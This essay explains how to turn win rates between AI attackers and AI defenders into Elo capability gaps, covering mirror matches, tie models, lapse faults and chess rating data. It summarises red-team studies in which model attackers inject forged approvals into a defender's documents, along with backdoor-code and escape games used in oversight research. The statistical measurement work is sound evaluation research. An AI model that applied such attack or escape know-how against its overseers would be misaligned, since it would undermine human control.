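# Estimating capability gaps when AI defenders win almost every head-to-head episode

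## How a win rate between an attacker and a defender becomes a capability gap

AI developers and outside testers sometimes set two AI systems against each other in a closed environment. The attacker tries to break into a network, extract a secret or take over a machine, and the defender tries to stop it. The test produces a win rate, but the people running it usually want to know how much less capable the attacker is than the defender, and how much it would have to improve before its attacks started to work. Suppose the attacker wins 5 of 1,000 episodes. To estimate the capability gap, testers have to convert that win rate to a scale on which differences are meaningful, and then subtract the part of the defender's advantage that comes from its position rather than its ability.

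An episode is one complete contest between the two systems in a fixed environment, with the same network, tools, time limit and rules each time. The attacker wins by reaching a stated goal, such as copying a protected file off the network, and the defender wins by preventing that. Some episodes end with neither side reaching its goal. These undecided episodes distort the estimate differently, and the figures below exclude them. The attacker win probability is the chance that the attacker wins one episode against a stated defender in a stated environment. If the attacker wins five of 1,000 episodes, the estimate is about 0.5%, with wide confidence limits because there are so few wins.

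### Why the target needs a defender

Undefended targets no longer separate strong attackers from one another. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which an attacker proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden string. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas human participants with 2025 chatbots and eight hours had almost never solved the harder ones. The RAND team concluded that evaluations should include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but conceded that such tests cost more to build and that their results depend on how good the defender is. That dependence is a reason to measure the gap between two players rather than a score for one.

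Adding a defender can completely change how well an attacker does. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, on simulated company networks with and without an AI defender. Without a defender, it captured 6 of 6 flags on a six-machine network and 20 of 30 on a thirty-machine one. Against a defending agent with full administrative access to every machine, it captured no flags on either network.

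A stronger defender can also reverse the ranking of attackers. In *ZERO-APT*, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested several attackers against three strengths of a language-model defender that watched system logs. One attacker, Aurora, computes its whole attack script in advance. Against the weakest defender, which caught very little, Aurora won all 80 runs in the four scenarios where its planned route was open, while their own adaptive attacker won 76. Against the strongest, Aurora won none of the 80 and the adaptive attacker won 46, so a test on a passive target would have ranked the two in the wrong order for a strong defender.

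### From a win rate to Elo points

The usual scale for relative strength comes from chess, where Arpad Elo devised it. Each player has a rating, and only the difference between two ratings matters. If the defender leads by D points, the Elo formula gives its probability p of winning an episode:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The base of 10 and the divisor of 400 are historical conventions, as Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, note in their study of weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. Testers start from the win rate, so they need the formula the other way round:

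D = 400 × log10( p / (1 − p) )

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds that the defender wins, and its logarithm is the log-odds. Elo points are therefore log-odds in different units (one unit of natural log-odds is about 174 points). In the hypothetical test, the defender won 995 episodes and lost 5, so the odds were 199 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 199 is 2.299, and multiplying that by 400 gives a gap of about 920 Elo points.

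| Defender wins | Odds on the defender | Attacker wins per 1,000 episodes | Defender's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 500 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 100 | 382 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 10 | 798 |
| 99.5% | 199 to 1 | 5 | 920 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 1 | 1,200 |

On the Elo scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, and about 120 points double them. The scale is useful here because effects that multiply the odds can be added or subtracted as points, which doesn't work with percentages. For example, if a head start doubles the defender's odds and better reasoning multiplies them by ten, together they multiply the odds by twenty, which adds about 520 points.

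However, the formula is only one example of a link function, the assumed curve that turns a difference in strength into a win probability, and nothing about computer intrusion guarantees that it is the right one.

### Taking out the role advantage

The 920 points are the defender's total advantage implied by the win rate. Some of that advantage may not come from the defender being more capable. On the professional-grade ranges that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used, the defender received the network's documentation, administrative credentials for its machines, access to the monitoring tools and a 30-minute head start. The attacker received a login to its own machine and a few outward-facing addresses. A weaker model might still win most of the time as the defender. The role advantage is the part of the defender's advantage that remains when the same model plays both sides, and the capability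 gap is the part that comes from the defender being more capable than the attacker.

Testers can measure the role advantage with a mirror match, in which one model plays both attacker and defender under the same rules. Continue the hypothetical test, and suppose that the defender's model also plays 1,000 episodes against itself and wins 950 of them from the defending side. The arithmetic is short:

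- Defender's advantage in the real match: 400 × log10(995/5), about 920 points.
- Role advantage in the mirror match: 400 × log10(950/50), about 512 points.
- Capability gap: 920 − 512, about 408 points.

Treating the whole 920 points as the capability gap would overstate it more than twofold. If neither role had an advantage, a 408-point gap would mean the stronger model winning about 91% of the time, a clear lead but well below 99.5%. An attacker that closed all 408 points would match the defender's model but still lose 19 episodes out of 20, because the role advantage would remain. The required margin, which is the number of points an attacker must gain before a stated attack reaches a stated success probability, can therefore be larger than the capability gap.

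In *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) use a role offset to rate language models playing the word game Undercover. Four "civilians" share one secret word, two "undercover" players hold a related one, and everybody gives descriptions and votes to eliminate suspects. Civilians won about two thirds of games at equal skill. That gives odds of 2 to 1, and 400 × log10(2) is about 120, so the researchers add 120 points to the civilian side before they compute the expected result. The offset can change with the words, because a new set can be easier or harder to tell apart, which shifts the balance between the roles. They therefore advise at least 60 calibration games with each new set, played by models of similar strength or by one model in every seat (a mirror match).

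The same caution applies to contests over computer systems, where small rule changes can greatly alter the role advantage. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested language-model attackers that try to talk a language-model defender into breaking its instructions, for instance by planting a forged approval in a document the defender has to process. In one experiment, the attacker succeeded in 31 of 54 episodes against a defender with no memory of earlier exchanges, and in 17 of 54 against one that remembered them. The models and the attacker's instructions stayed the same, but memory moved the defender from about 52 Elo points behind to about 135 ahead, a swing of 187 points. The counts are small, so the swing is a rough estimate, but the result of a mirror match without defender memory is clearly the wrong one to subtract from that of a real match with it.

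The estimated gap also depends on which model plays the mirror match. Engels and colleagues give every model two ratings, one for guarding and one for attacking, and fit both from the win rates between all pairs of models. The defender's advantage is the defending model's guarding rating minus the attacking model's attacking rating. Subtracting the defender's advantage in a mirror match leaves the difference between the two models' attacking ratings if the defender's model plays the mirror match, or the difference between their guarding ratings if the attacker's model plays it. The two results agree only if the difference between guarding and attacking ratings is the same for both models.

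In practice, different models' mirror matches may not give the same role advantage. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, with 105 episodes per pairing, including three mirror matches. The attacker won 15 of the 105 episodes when Opus faced itself, 7 when GPT-5.4 did and 24 when Gemini did. Those counts convert to role advantages of roughly 311, 458 and 211 points. When GPT-5.4 attacked Opus, it won 3 of 105, a defender's advantage of about 613 points. The capability gap between those two models is then roughly 300 points if the role advantage is taken from the Opus mirror match, and roughly 150 if it is taken from the GPT-5.4 one. Three wins are far too few to support either figure, and some of the disagreement may be noise. But a tester who reports a single gap should at least say which model played itself.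 The defender's mirror match is the better choice for estimating how far an attacker would have to improve *as an attacker*.

Role advantages also shift as models get better. In a game where the attacker hides a backdoor in a program and the guard has to spot it, Engels and colleagues found that attacking ratings rose faster with general capability than guarding ratings did. In debate and in a role-played escape scenario, guarding ratings rose while attacking ratings stayed roughly flat. The advantage therefore shifts toward the attacker in the backdoor game and toward the guard in the other two, so the result of a mirror match between last year's models is a poor estimate of the result between this year's.

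### What published contests look like

Several experiments from 2026 come near the hypothetical test without matching it.

In Zheng and Zhu's work, Claude Opus 4.7 ran the attacker, the defender and a judge that ruled on each round, so their main series resembles a mirror match. The attacker won 94, 77 and 52 of 100 runs as the defender grew stronger. In Elo points, the role advantage was about −478, −210 and −14, which means the attacker had the better role under these rules, though only barely at the top defender level. At that level, the same model won only 37 of 100 runs when Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, replaced the paper's specialised attacking system, a difference of about 106 points. A "player" here is therefore a model together with its tools and scaffolding, and if a mirror match equalises only the model, the estimated role advantage also includes the effect of differences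 in tools and scaffolding.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used Opus 4.6 as both attacker and defender in two larger exercises. The attacker took over one defended network in about 12 hours, compared with about 4 hours without a defender, and made no progress on the other. They ran only one defended session per exercise and defender model, so there is no win rate to convert into a capability gap.

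Two further experiments do not fit the format because one side is not the kind of player the hypothetical test assumes. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) measures whether AI attackers can keep a foothold on a system they have entered. Switching on the system's built-in security controls, which involve no AI defender, cut the attackers' success by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3% of 128 tasks. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) covers defenders trained by reinforcement learning against an automated attacker, and five experienced people did the same defensive job for comparison. It compares the agents by their returns, the reward totals that such training maximises, and these do not translate into Elo points.

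The closest example of a defender winning almost every episode comes from Jain and colleagues, and it depends on where an episode ends. Their attackers had up to 15 rounds per episode and learned from each refusal. In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% of episodes against Opus, 0% against GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini, with 315 episodes per defender. Over all 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of the same episodes. If the three attackers count as one opponent, scoring all 15 rounds instead of only the first cuts Gemini's lead as a defender from roughly 800 points to under 280, with no change in the models. Jain and colleagues also ran a much larger open competition, in which entrants wrote the attacking and defending software and both sides used one small model, gpt-oss-20b. Attackers won 3,439 of 17,584 scored episodes. That is ample data for estimating a role advantage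 of about 246 points, but a defender that loses one episode in five is far from the range where attacker wins become rare.

No defender in these experiments won 99% or more of full-length episodes against an AI attacker over enough episodes to estimate the rate with any precision. Such a result may exist elsewhere, including inside the AI companies.

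## Why the win-probability curve goes flat when defenders almost always win

Suppose one defender leads an attacker by 1,200 Elo points and another leads it by 1,600. The attacker's odds are ten times worse against the stronger defender, but the difference would be hard to detect in 1,000 episodes. Testers would expect one attacker win against the weaker defender and 0.1 against the stronger. They would have a 37% chance of seeing no attacker wins against the weaker defender and a 90% chance against the stronger. The curve of win rate against strength is almost flat in this range.

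The Elo formula alone flattens the win-probability curve when defenders almost always win. The curve also goes flat if faults in the test give the attacker a few wins regardless of skill, or if skill at this contest has stopped rising with general capability. These causes look alike in a table of wins and losses, but they need different remedies.

### How little one episode tells

Differentiating the Elo formula gives the slope of the curve, where p is the defender's win probability and D is its lead in Elo points:

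dp/dD = (ln 10 / 400) × p(1 − p)

The constant is about 0.0058. The product p(1 − p) is the same whichever side's win probability is used. It is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%.

The slope alone makes the problem look worse than it is, because the random noise also shrinks when one side nearly always wins. The variance of a single episode's result is p(1 − p). Fisher information, the standard measure of how much one observation narrows an estimate, is the squared slope divided by that variance:

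I = (ln 10 / 400)² × p(1 − p)

| Attacker win probability | Change in win rate per 100 Elo points, at the local slope | Information per episode, relative to an even match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.4 percentage points | 1 |
| 1% | 0.57 percentage points | about 1/25 |
| 0.1% | 0.058 percentage points | about 1/250 |

By this measure, 1,000 episodes at a 0.1% attacker win probability give about as much information about the gap as four episodes between equally matched opponents. When attacker wins are rare, p(1 − p) is almost equal to the attacker win probability p, so the information in a test is roughly proportional to the number of attacker wins. The hundreds of defender wins add very little beyond setting the denominator of the attacker's win rate.

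### What happens at zero wins

The usual way to fit an Elo gap is maximum likelihood, which picks the value of D that makes the observed results most probable. If the defender wins all 1,000 episodes of a hypothetical test, the probability of that result is p^1000, where p is the defender's chance of winning one episode. This is 37% for a lead of 1,200 points, 90% for 1,600 and 99% for 2,000. It keeps rising as D grows, so the maximum-likelihood gap is infinite. Fitting software will still print a number, but it only marks where the search stopped. Resampling the episodes to get an error bar doesn't expose the problem, because every resample also consists of 1,000 defender wins.

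Fitting many models together helps somewhat. A pair with no attacker wins can still get a finite gap, because each model's other matches constrain its ratings. But a guard that won every episode against every attacker would have no finite rating in a fit like that of Engels and colleagues. They fit ratings by maximum likelihood, in the form of minimising cross-entropy, and the loss function they give has no penalty term to keep ratings finite.

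Testers can force a finite answer with a prior, which is a belief about the gap stated before the test, or with a penalty on extreme values, which has the same effect. One simple version adds a fraction of a fictitious win to each side before computing the odds. The table applies three such additions to two hypothetical tests of 1,000 episodes.

| Fictitious wins added to each side | Estimated lead after 0 attacker wins | Estimated lead after 5 attacker wins |
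|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 916 |
| 0.5 | 1,320 | 903 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 888 |

The choice moves the estimate by 28 points when the attacker has five wins and by 400 when it has none. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero has a similar effect. A standard deviation of 400 points gives a lead of about 1,160, and one of 800 points gives about 1,370. After zero wins, the data support only a lower bound on the lead. The estimate from a penalised fit then comes largely from the prior, so a tester who publishes the estimate should publish the prior too.

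### Faults that put a floor under attacker wins

Attackers can also win for reasons unrelated to skill, such as when the defender's process crashes, the scoring script misreads a log, or somebody starts the defender without access to the machines it should protect. Such faults might, for example, give an attacker about five wins in 1,000 episodes even if it could never beat a working defender.

Psychologists who measure perception have a standard treatment for this. A person who can plainly see a flash of light still presses the wrong button now and then, so the curve that relates brightness to correct answers levels off below 100%. Researchers add a lapse parameter to the fitted curve, which is the rate of errors that have nothing to do with the stimulus. If λ is the chance that a fault gives the attacker the episode, the same idea applied here is:

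observed attacker win rate = λ + (1 − λ) × attacker win probability

With λ at 0.5%, the readings from an ordinary Elo conversion bunch up below 920 points:

| True lead in Elo points | Lead that the observed win rate implies |
|---|---|
| 400 | 391 |
| 800 | 729 |
| 1,200 | 888 |
| 1,600 | 916 |
| 2,000 | 919 |

The earlier hypothetical result of 5 attacker wins in 1,000 episodes could therefore mean that the test is faultless and the defender leads by 920 points, or that the test has a 0.5% fault rate and the defender's lead is far larger.

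Faults that favour the defender usually matter much less. If a random 0.5% of episodes are wrongly counted as defender wins, attacker wins fall by 0.5% and the estimated gap rises by less than one point. The exception is a scorer that specifically misses attacker wins. If it misses half of them, the estimate rises by about 120 points.

Testers cannot estimate both λ and the gap from a single win rate. They could fit both by running the attacker against defenders of several strengths, because weakening the defender would increase genuine wins but not fault wins. An easier check is to run an attacker that does nothing. Any win it gets is a fault, but it misses a misconfigured defender, which only a competent attacker would exploit.

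The most direct remedy is to audit every attacker win, which is feasible because there are so few. The auditor checks that the defender had its intended access, that the attacker reached its goal, and that the scorer recorded the right result. If three of the five attacker wins in the hypothetical test are faults, the record becomes 995 to 2 and the defender's lead rises from about 920 points to about 1,079. If all five are faults, no attacker wins remain and the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite again. The auditor should also check a sample of the defender's wins, because removing false attacker wins without adding missed ones pushes the estimate up.

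Episodes that the attacker wins because the defender was misconfigured are harder to handle. If defenders in real use would be misconfigured just as often, these episodes should count toward the attacker's win probability, because the attacker would win them in practice too, but they still don't measure the capability gap.

### Skill that stops responding to general capability

A flat curve can also be an accurate picture of the contest. Two players who have mastered noughts and crosses will draw every game however much cleverer one of them becomes. Engels and colleagues build this into a model that links a system's general capability, g, to its rating in one role of one game. The model has two plateaus with a straight line between them:

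- rating = E₁ if g is at or below a threshold g₁
- rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g lies between g₁ and g₂
- rating = E₂ if g is at or above a threshold g₂

A system with general capability below g₁ is too weak to play the game usefully, and above g₂ further capability no longer improves its game rating. Between the two, each extra point of general capability raises the game rating by α points, the slope of the line. The researchers measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one, which they call an imperfect proxy.

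The first test of the model used Counting-to-21, a simple number game with a known winning strategy. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs played one another. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose linearly among stronger ones, and flattened again once the programs had found the winning strategy.

The team then studied four oversight games: Mafia and the three described earlier, which are debate, backdoor and Wargames (the escape game). For each game, they chose between a straight line and versions with one or two plateaus, using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

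| Game | Test material | Attacking ratings as capability rises | Guarding ratings as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | One attacker against five guards | Rise | Rise faster |
| Debate | 20 questions from each of four datasets | Roughly flat | Rise on three datasets, mostly flat on one |
| Backdoor Code | 225 programming problems | Rise steeply | Rise slowly |
| Wargames | 50 runs per pair of models | Roughly flat | Rise |

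The attacking ratings in Wargames were flat, and the results hardly changed when the researchers altered the rules to try to make attacking skill rise with general capability. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers produced more entries that worked, but a working entry was no more likely to get past the guard. This suggests the attacking ratings there could level off once nearly every entry works, although the models tested had not reached that point.

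These slopes come from at most 14 models, whose Chatbot Arena ratings span only 274 points, so they are weak evidence about much stronger systems. The number of runs also limits the largest finite lead that can be estimated from a single pair of models. With 50 runs, the lowest attacker win rate above zero is 2%, which corresponds to a defender lead of about 676 points.

Predictions about the next attacker depend heavily on the slope. Suppose the defender has the same hypothetical 920-point lead, and a new attacker gains 300 points of general capability while the defender stays the same. If the attacking slope is 1, the attacker's win probability rises from 0.5% to about 2.7%. With a slope of 2 it rises to about 14%, and on a plateau it stays at 0.5%.

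Which plateau the attacker is on also matters. An attacker above g₂ can't improve further at this contest, while one below g₁ may have the same near-zero win rates for several model generations and then start to climb with the next model. Running more episodes with the same two players won't distinguish these cases, and neither will an audit, since the few wins may all be genuine. Testers need attackers with a wide range of general capability, all playing the same defender. Even then, results from the lower plateau don't show where it ends.

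### The tail of the curve is an assumption

Everything so far has used the logistic curve, the modern form of the Elo formula. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) used the bell-shaped normal curve. The doc.surf encyclopedia entry *elo rating system* quotes his reasoning. Elo set the standard deviation of one player's performances at 200 points, so the difference between two players' performances has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283.

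The logistic curve follows from a different assumption about how performance varies. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* shows that the curve results if each player's performances follow a Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided with a long upper tail. Berg calls the model restrictive because it gives every player's distribution the same spread and shape.

In the middle of the range the choice hardly matters. In the tail it matters a great deal:

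| Attacker win probability | Defender's lead, logistic curve | Defender's lead, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 191 | 191 |
| 10% | 382 | 362 |
| 1% | 798 | 658 |
| 0.5% | 920 | 729 |
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 874 |
| 0.01% | 1,600 | 1,052 |

A defender lead of 1,200 points means one attacker win in about 1,000 episodes under the logistic curve and one in about 90,000 under the normal curve. The attacker's win rate also rises faster per point gained under the normal curve. Raising it from 0.05% to 0.1% takes about 57 points, compared with about 120 under the logistic curve.

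The choice of curve also affects the capability gap. Under the normal curve, the 408-point gap in the earlier mirror-match example becomes about 263 points (729 − 465, using unrounded values). The result also depends on the normal curve's spread. If the attacker's performances vary with a standard deviation of 400 points instead of 200, an attacker win probability of 0.1% means the defender's lead is about 1,380 points.

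Testing which curve is right takes at least three players, because either curve can match any win rate between two players with a suitable lead. Suppose A beats B in 85% of episodes and B beats C in 85%. The logistic curve predicts that A beats C in 97.0% of episodes, and the normal curve predicts 98.1%. Telling these predictions apart takes many episodes, and it takes even more episodes where the gaps are wider and the curves diverge. Uncertainty about which curve is right also affects any estimate that extrapolates from weakened defenders to a full-strength one.

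### How the Elo curve fares in chess

Chess has by far the most data on this question, because FIDE, the international chess federation, keeps the results of millions of rated games. Chess scores count a draw as half a win, so they are not pure win rates.

Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, compared 1.54 million games with FIDE's table of expected scores. Favourites rated exactly 400 points higher scored 88.2% over 836 games, against an expected 92%. That 92% matches the normal curve; the logistic formula gives 90.9%. The shortfall was consistent enough that multiplying every rating difference by 5/6 brought the expected scores into line with the results.

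The same data offer a rough check for a floor on the underdog's score. Sonas asked whether chess is chaotic enough to cap the favourite's score below 100%, and found no sign of a cap below 98%. Favourites with leads of 700 to 900 points scored between 98% and 100%. These results are too coarse to rule out a floor of 0.5%, which would be enough to ruin an estimate of a 1,200-point lead.

Later data show a larger shortfall. According to *FIDE Mathematician Proposes Changes To Improve Rating Accuracy*, players rated 400 points above their opponents scored 87% in 2008–2012 and 79% in 2021–2023. The logistic formula predicts those scores for leads of about 330 and 230 points. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, attributes the shortfall to the ratings rather than the curve. Among players rated between 1000 and 2000, differences in actual performance were only about 60%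 as large as the published rating differences. He traces this mainly to new players whose first ratings were too low and who then took points from their opponents. In March 2024, FIDE adopted his correction, a one-time rating increase for players below 2000.

If the ratings are only too spread out, multiplying rating differences by one constant should correct the whole curve. *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* (Sonas, 2020) has scores for a rough check. Between 2017 and 2019, players rated in the 1900s scored 86.6% against players in the 1400s, over 22,150 games. They scored 96% against the 1100s and 97% against the 1000s. The table converts each score to a rating lead under both curves and divides that lead by the approximate rating difference.

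| Rating difference | Favourite's score | Lead under the logistic curve | Share of the rating difference | Lead under the normal curve | Share of the rating difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 500 | 86.6% | 324 | 0.65 | 313 | 0.63 |
| about 800 | 96% | 552 | 0.69 | 495 | 0.62 |
| about 900 | 97% | 604 | 0.67 | 532 | 0.59 |

Both sets of shares are fairly steady, so either curve fits if its scale is free to vary. The curves disagree over a 0.1% win rate, but the scores only go up to 97%, which is too far from that extreme to distinguish the two tails.

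The scale isn't constant across players either. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, fitted win curves to 7.67 million games, after adjusting older ratings for the drift. The formula's divisor, estimated separately for each level of play, ranged from about 320 to 444 and was lowest for the strongest players. His curves treat draws separately, so these divisors aren't directly comparable with Elo's 400. Milvang found that the variation made little difference to his simulations and used 370 throughout. That is reasonable for ordinary tournament games, but the choice matters more at extreme win probabilities. At 0.1%, a divisor of 320 implies a rating gap of about 960 points, while 444 implies about 1,330.

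Berg's results are perhaps the most relevant to AI systems, because they include games between machines. In about 2.1 million games between strong human players, underdogs did better against much higher-rated opponents than the formula predicts. In nearly 100,000 games between chess engines rated above 2,900, underdogs did worse than predicted. Berg fitted a straight line to the prediction errors, so the figures for the largest gaps are extrapolations, but the direction of the error is clear for both humans and engines. An attacker win rate of 0.5% therefore implies that the defender leads by more than 920 points if contests between AI attackers and defenders resemble human chess, and by less than 920 if they resemble engine chess. None of the attacker–defender experiments described earlier produced enough rare wins to show which pattern applies.

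## How undecided episodes change the estimate

Testers have to decide how to count undecided episodes before they can compute the defender's lead. An episode can end undecided in several ways:

- Time runs out while the attacker is still working.
- The attacker gains a foothold, such as a working login, but never reaches the file it came for.
- The defender stops the attack by shutting down the service it was supposed to keep running.

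These endings have little in common except that nobody won. A timeout depends on the time limit as much as on the players. For instance, the 12-hour takeover in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' exercise would have counted as undecided under an eight-hour limit.

### One set of results under four rules

Suppose a hypothetical test of 1,000 episodes ends with 5 attacker wins, 895 defender wins and 100 undecided episodes.

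| Treatment of the 100 undecided episodes | Odds on the defender | Defender's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as defender wins | 995 to 5 | 920 |
| Drop them | 895 to 5 | 901 |
| Fit Davidson's tie model | 895 to 5 | 901 |
| Give each side half a point | 945 to 55 | 494 |

Counting them all as attacker wins would give 372 points.

The first three rules give nearly the same estimate here only because undecided episodes are much rarer than defender wins. If the test had 5 attacker wins, 95 defender wins and 900 undecided episodes, counting the undecided ones as defender wins would still give 920 points, but dropping them would give 512 and counting each as half a point would give 31.

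Half-point scoring also makes the estimate insensitive to the attacker's actual wins. In the original example, 50 of the attacker's 55 points come from undecided episodes. If the attacker won 10 episodes instead of 5, and the defender won 5 fewer, the defender's lead would fall by 121 rating points with undecided episodes dropped, but by only 16 with half-point scoring.

### Davidson's model and the alternatives

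*Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) shows that dropping undecided episodes gives each player's chance of winning if they replay every draw until somebody wins, as chess players often did in the early nineteenth century. In the example, the attacker would win 5 of 900 such contests, or 0.56%.

Davidson's model, from 1970, keeps the undecided episodes and gives them a probability of their own:

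P(undecided) = ν × √( P(attacker wins) × P(defender wins) )

The parameter ν sets how common undecided episodes are. If d and a are the strengths of the defender and attacker, the model gives:

P(defender wins) = d / ( d + a + ν√(d × a) )

For a single pair of players, the best fit always sets d/a to defender wins over attacker wins, here 179, so the lead is the same as when undecided episodes are dropped. The fitted ν is 100 / √(895 × 5), or about 1.49. The model also predicts how often episodes will be undecided. If the attacker gained 400 points, it would win about 4% of all episodes, the defender would win 71%, and 25% would be undecided.

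Edwards reports that the statistician H. A. David questioned whether draws should have no effect on the gap between two players. If one player beats another 48 to 24 without draws, the strength ratio is 2. If the result is 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws, the score is the same when each draw counts as half a win, but Davidson's model doubles the ratio to 4. Edwards finds this undesirable, since many draws suggest that two players are close in strength. He proposes first estimating the strengths in a way that agrees with half-point scoring, and only then fitting the draw parameter.

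That intuition is weaker for computer attacks, because an attacker that runs out of time may never have come close to succeeding, whereas two chess players who draw have each stopped the other from winning.

Rao and Kupper's alternative, from 1967, does treat undecided episodes as close contests. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, describe it as a threshold on a hidden variable, and *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) spells out a rule of this kind. The two sides' performances in an episode differ by a random amount centred on the true lead, D. The defender wins if the difference exceeds a threshold γ, the attacker wins if it falls below −γ, and anything in between is undecided. With the logistic curve, the example gives two equations:

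- D − γ = 400 × log10(895/105), about 372 points.
- D + γ = 400 × log10(995/5), about 920 points.

The lead is therefore about 646 points, midway between the two extremes, with a threshold of about 274.

Results from one pair of players can't show which model is right, because both models exactly reproduce the pair's counts of attacker wins, defender wins and undecided episodes. If the attacker gained 400 points, Rao and Kupper's model predicts that 49% of episodes would be undecided, while Davidson's predicts 25%. A test with a stronger attacker could therefore distinguish the models. Their predictions for the attacker's wins are close, at 4.8% and 4.0%.

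Half-point scoring also contains a tie model, though it looks simpler than either of the other two. Szczecinski and Djebbi show that the Elo algorithm with half points for draws implicitly assumes that a player's probability of winning is the square of its expected score. In the example, the defender's expected score is 0.945, which implies about 893 defender wins, 104 undecided episodes and 3 attacker wins per 1,000 episodes. That is close to the actual counts, even though the lead is only 494 points.

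The half-point scale implicitly uses Davidson's model with ν fixed at 2 and every lead halved, so the difference between 494 and 901 points is largely one of scale. On the half-point scale, a 400-point gain would raise the attacker win probability to about 14%. A tester who takes the lead from one scale and the effect of an extra point from the other will therefore get the required margin badly wrong.

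Mirror matches need the same care. Suppose the defender's model also plays 1,000 hypothetical episodes against itself, with 800 defender wins, 50 attacker wins and 150 undecided. Applying one rule to both matches gives these capability gaps:

| Treatment of undecided episodes | Defender's advantage | Role advantage | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender wins | 920 | 512 | 408 |
| Dropped, or Davidson's model | 901 | 482 | 419 |
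| Rao and Kupper's model | 646 | 376 | 270 |
| Half a point each | 494 | 338 | 156 |

The estimate can be misleading if the lead and the role advantage are calculated under different scoring rules. For example, the lead is 494 points when undecided episodes count as half a point. Subtracting the 512-point role advantage, calculated under a different rule, would suggest that the attacker is the more capable model.

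Fitting many pairs together with a single ν is also risky. Glickman (2025) notes in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* that ties may be more likely between stronger competitors, and that common models with ties often fit real data poorly. If ties are also more likely between stronger AI systems, a ν estimated from weaker systems would be wrong for stronger ones.

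### Choosing a rule

A tester who wants to know how often an attack succeeds under these exact conditions should count every undecided episode as a failed attack. The attacker's win probability is then 0.5%, which corresponds to a gap of 920 points. Counting episodes this way is usually the right starting point for estimating a required margin. However, if real attackers would face no deadline, a timeout is an unfinished attack. The tester can then rerun a sample of those episodes with a longer limit, or report the range from 372 to 920 points, which covers every way the 100 episodes might have ended.

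Dropping undecided episodes works for comparing the two sides in episodes that one of them wins. It can mislead if undecided episodes differ from the rest, for instance because a cautious attacker hides until time runs out whenever it expects to lose. For a single pair, Davidson's model gives the same lead as dropping undecided episodes, and it is the better choice when the tester also wants to predict how many future episodes will be undecided. Rao and Kupper's model fits if the undecided episodes are the close ones, and logs of the attacker's progress can help check this.

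Half points make sense if an undecided episode is worth half a win to each side, as in a chess tournament, but it is hard to think of an intrusion that meets this condition. *Extended Bradley-Terry models (2010)*, a set of lecture slides, calls the half-point treatment "crude".

Testers should decide before the test starts how to score episodes in which the defender shuts the service down. A shutdown is a successful defence if the attacker wanted to steal a file and the owner could tolerate an hour offline, but it achieves the attacker's goal if that goal was to take the service offline. Whatever rule testers choose, they should publish the numbers of defender wins, attacker wins and undecided episodes, and explain why episodes were undecided, so that others can apply a different rule.

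### How computer chess deals with draws

Chess engine testers have dealt with this problem for years, because the best engines now draw most games that start from an even position. In *Ways to avoid "Draw Death" in Computer Chess*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess, Ed Schröder gave an example in which one engine scores 50.5% against another in three matches of different lengths and never loses a game.

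| Games | Wins | Draws | Elo difference, half points for draws | Score over spread, per game | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 3.5 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 3.5 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 3.5 | 0.10 | 10.1 |

Schröder felt that 100 wins and no losses should count for far more than 3.5 points, and suggested 200 to 300. Another programmer, Álvaro Begué, answered that an Elo difference describes the expected result of one game, which is the same in all three matches. Dropping the draws doesn't help either, since scores of 1–0 and 100–0 both give an infinite Elo difference.

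The longer match gives more certainty about who is stronger. Kai Laskos, a physicist on the forum, measured this by dividing the score above 50% by its standard deviation. For one game, the score above 50% is 0.005 and the standard deviation is about 0.05, so the ratio is about 0.10. Multiplying this ratio by the square root of the number of games gives the t-value, which distinguishes the three matches. A t-value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 95% level.

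The ratio for a single game is called normalized Elo. It is the same for Schröder's three matches but lower for a match with the same score and no draws. If an engine wins 5,050 games and loses 4,950, the spread is 0.5 and the ratio is only 0.01. Since the number of games needed is proportional to the inverse square of normalized Elo, a tester would need about 100 times as many games as in Schröder's matches to be equally sure of the winner.

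Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, uses this property in its public testing system. According to *Fishtest Mathematics*, the developers set the limits of each test in normalized Elo so that the test's expected length doesn't depend on the share of draws or the choice of openings.

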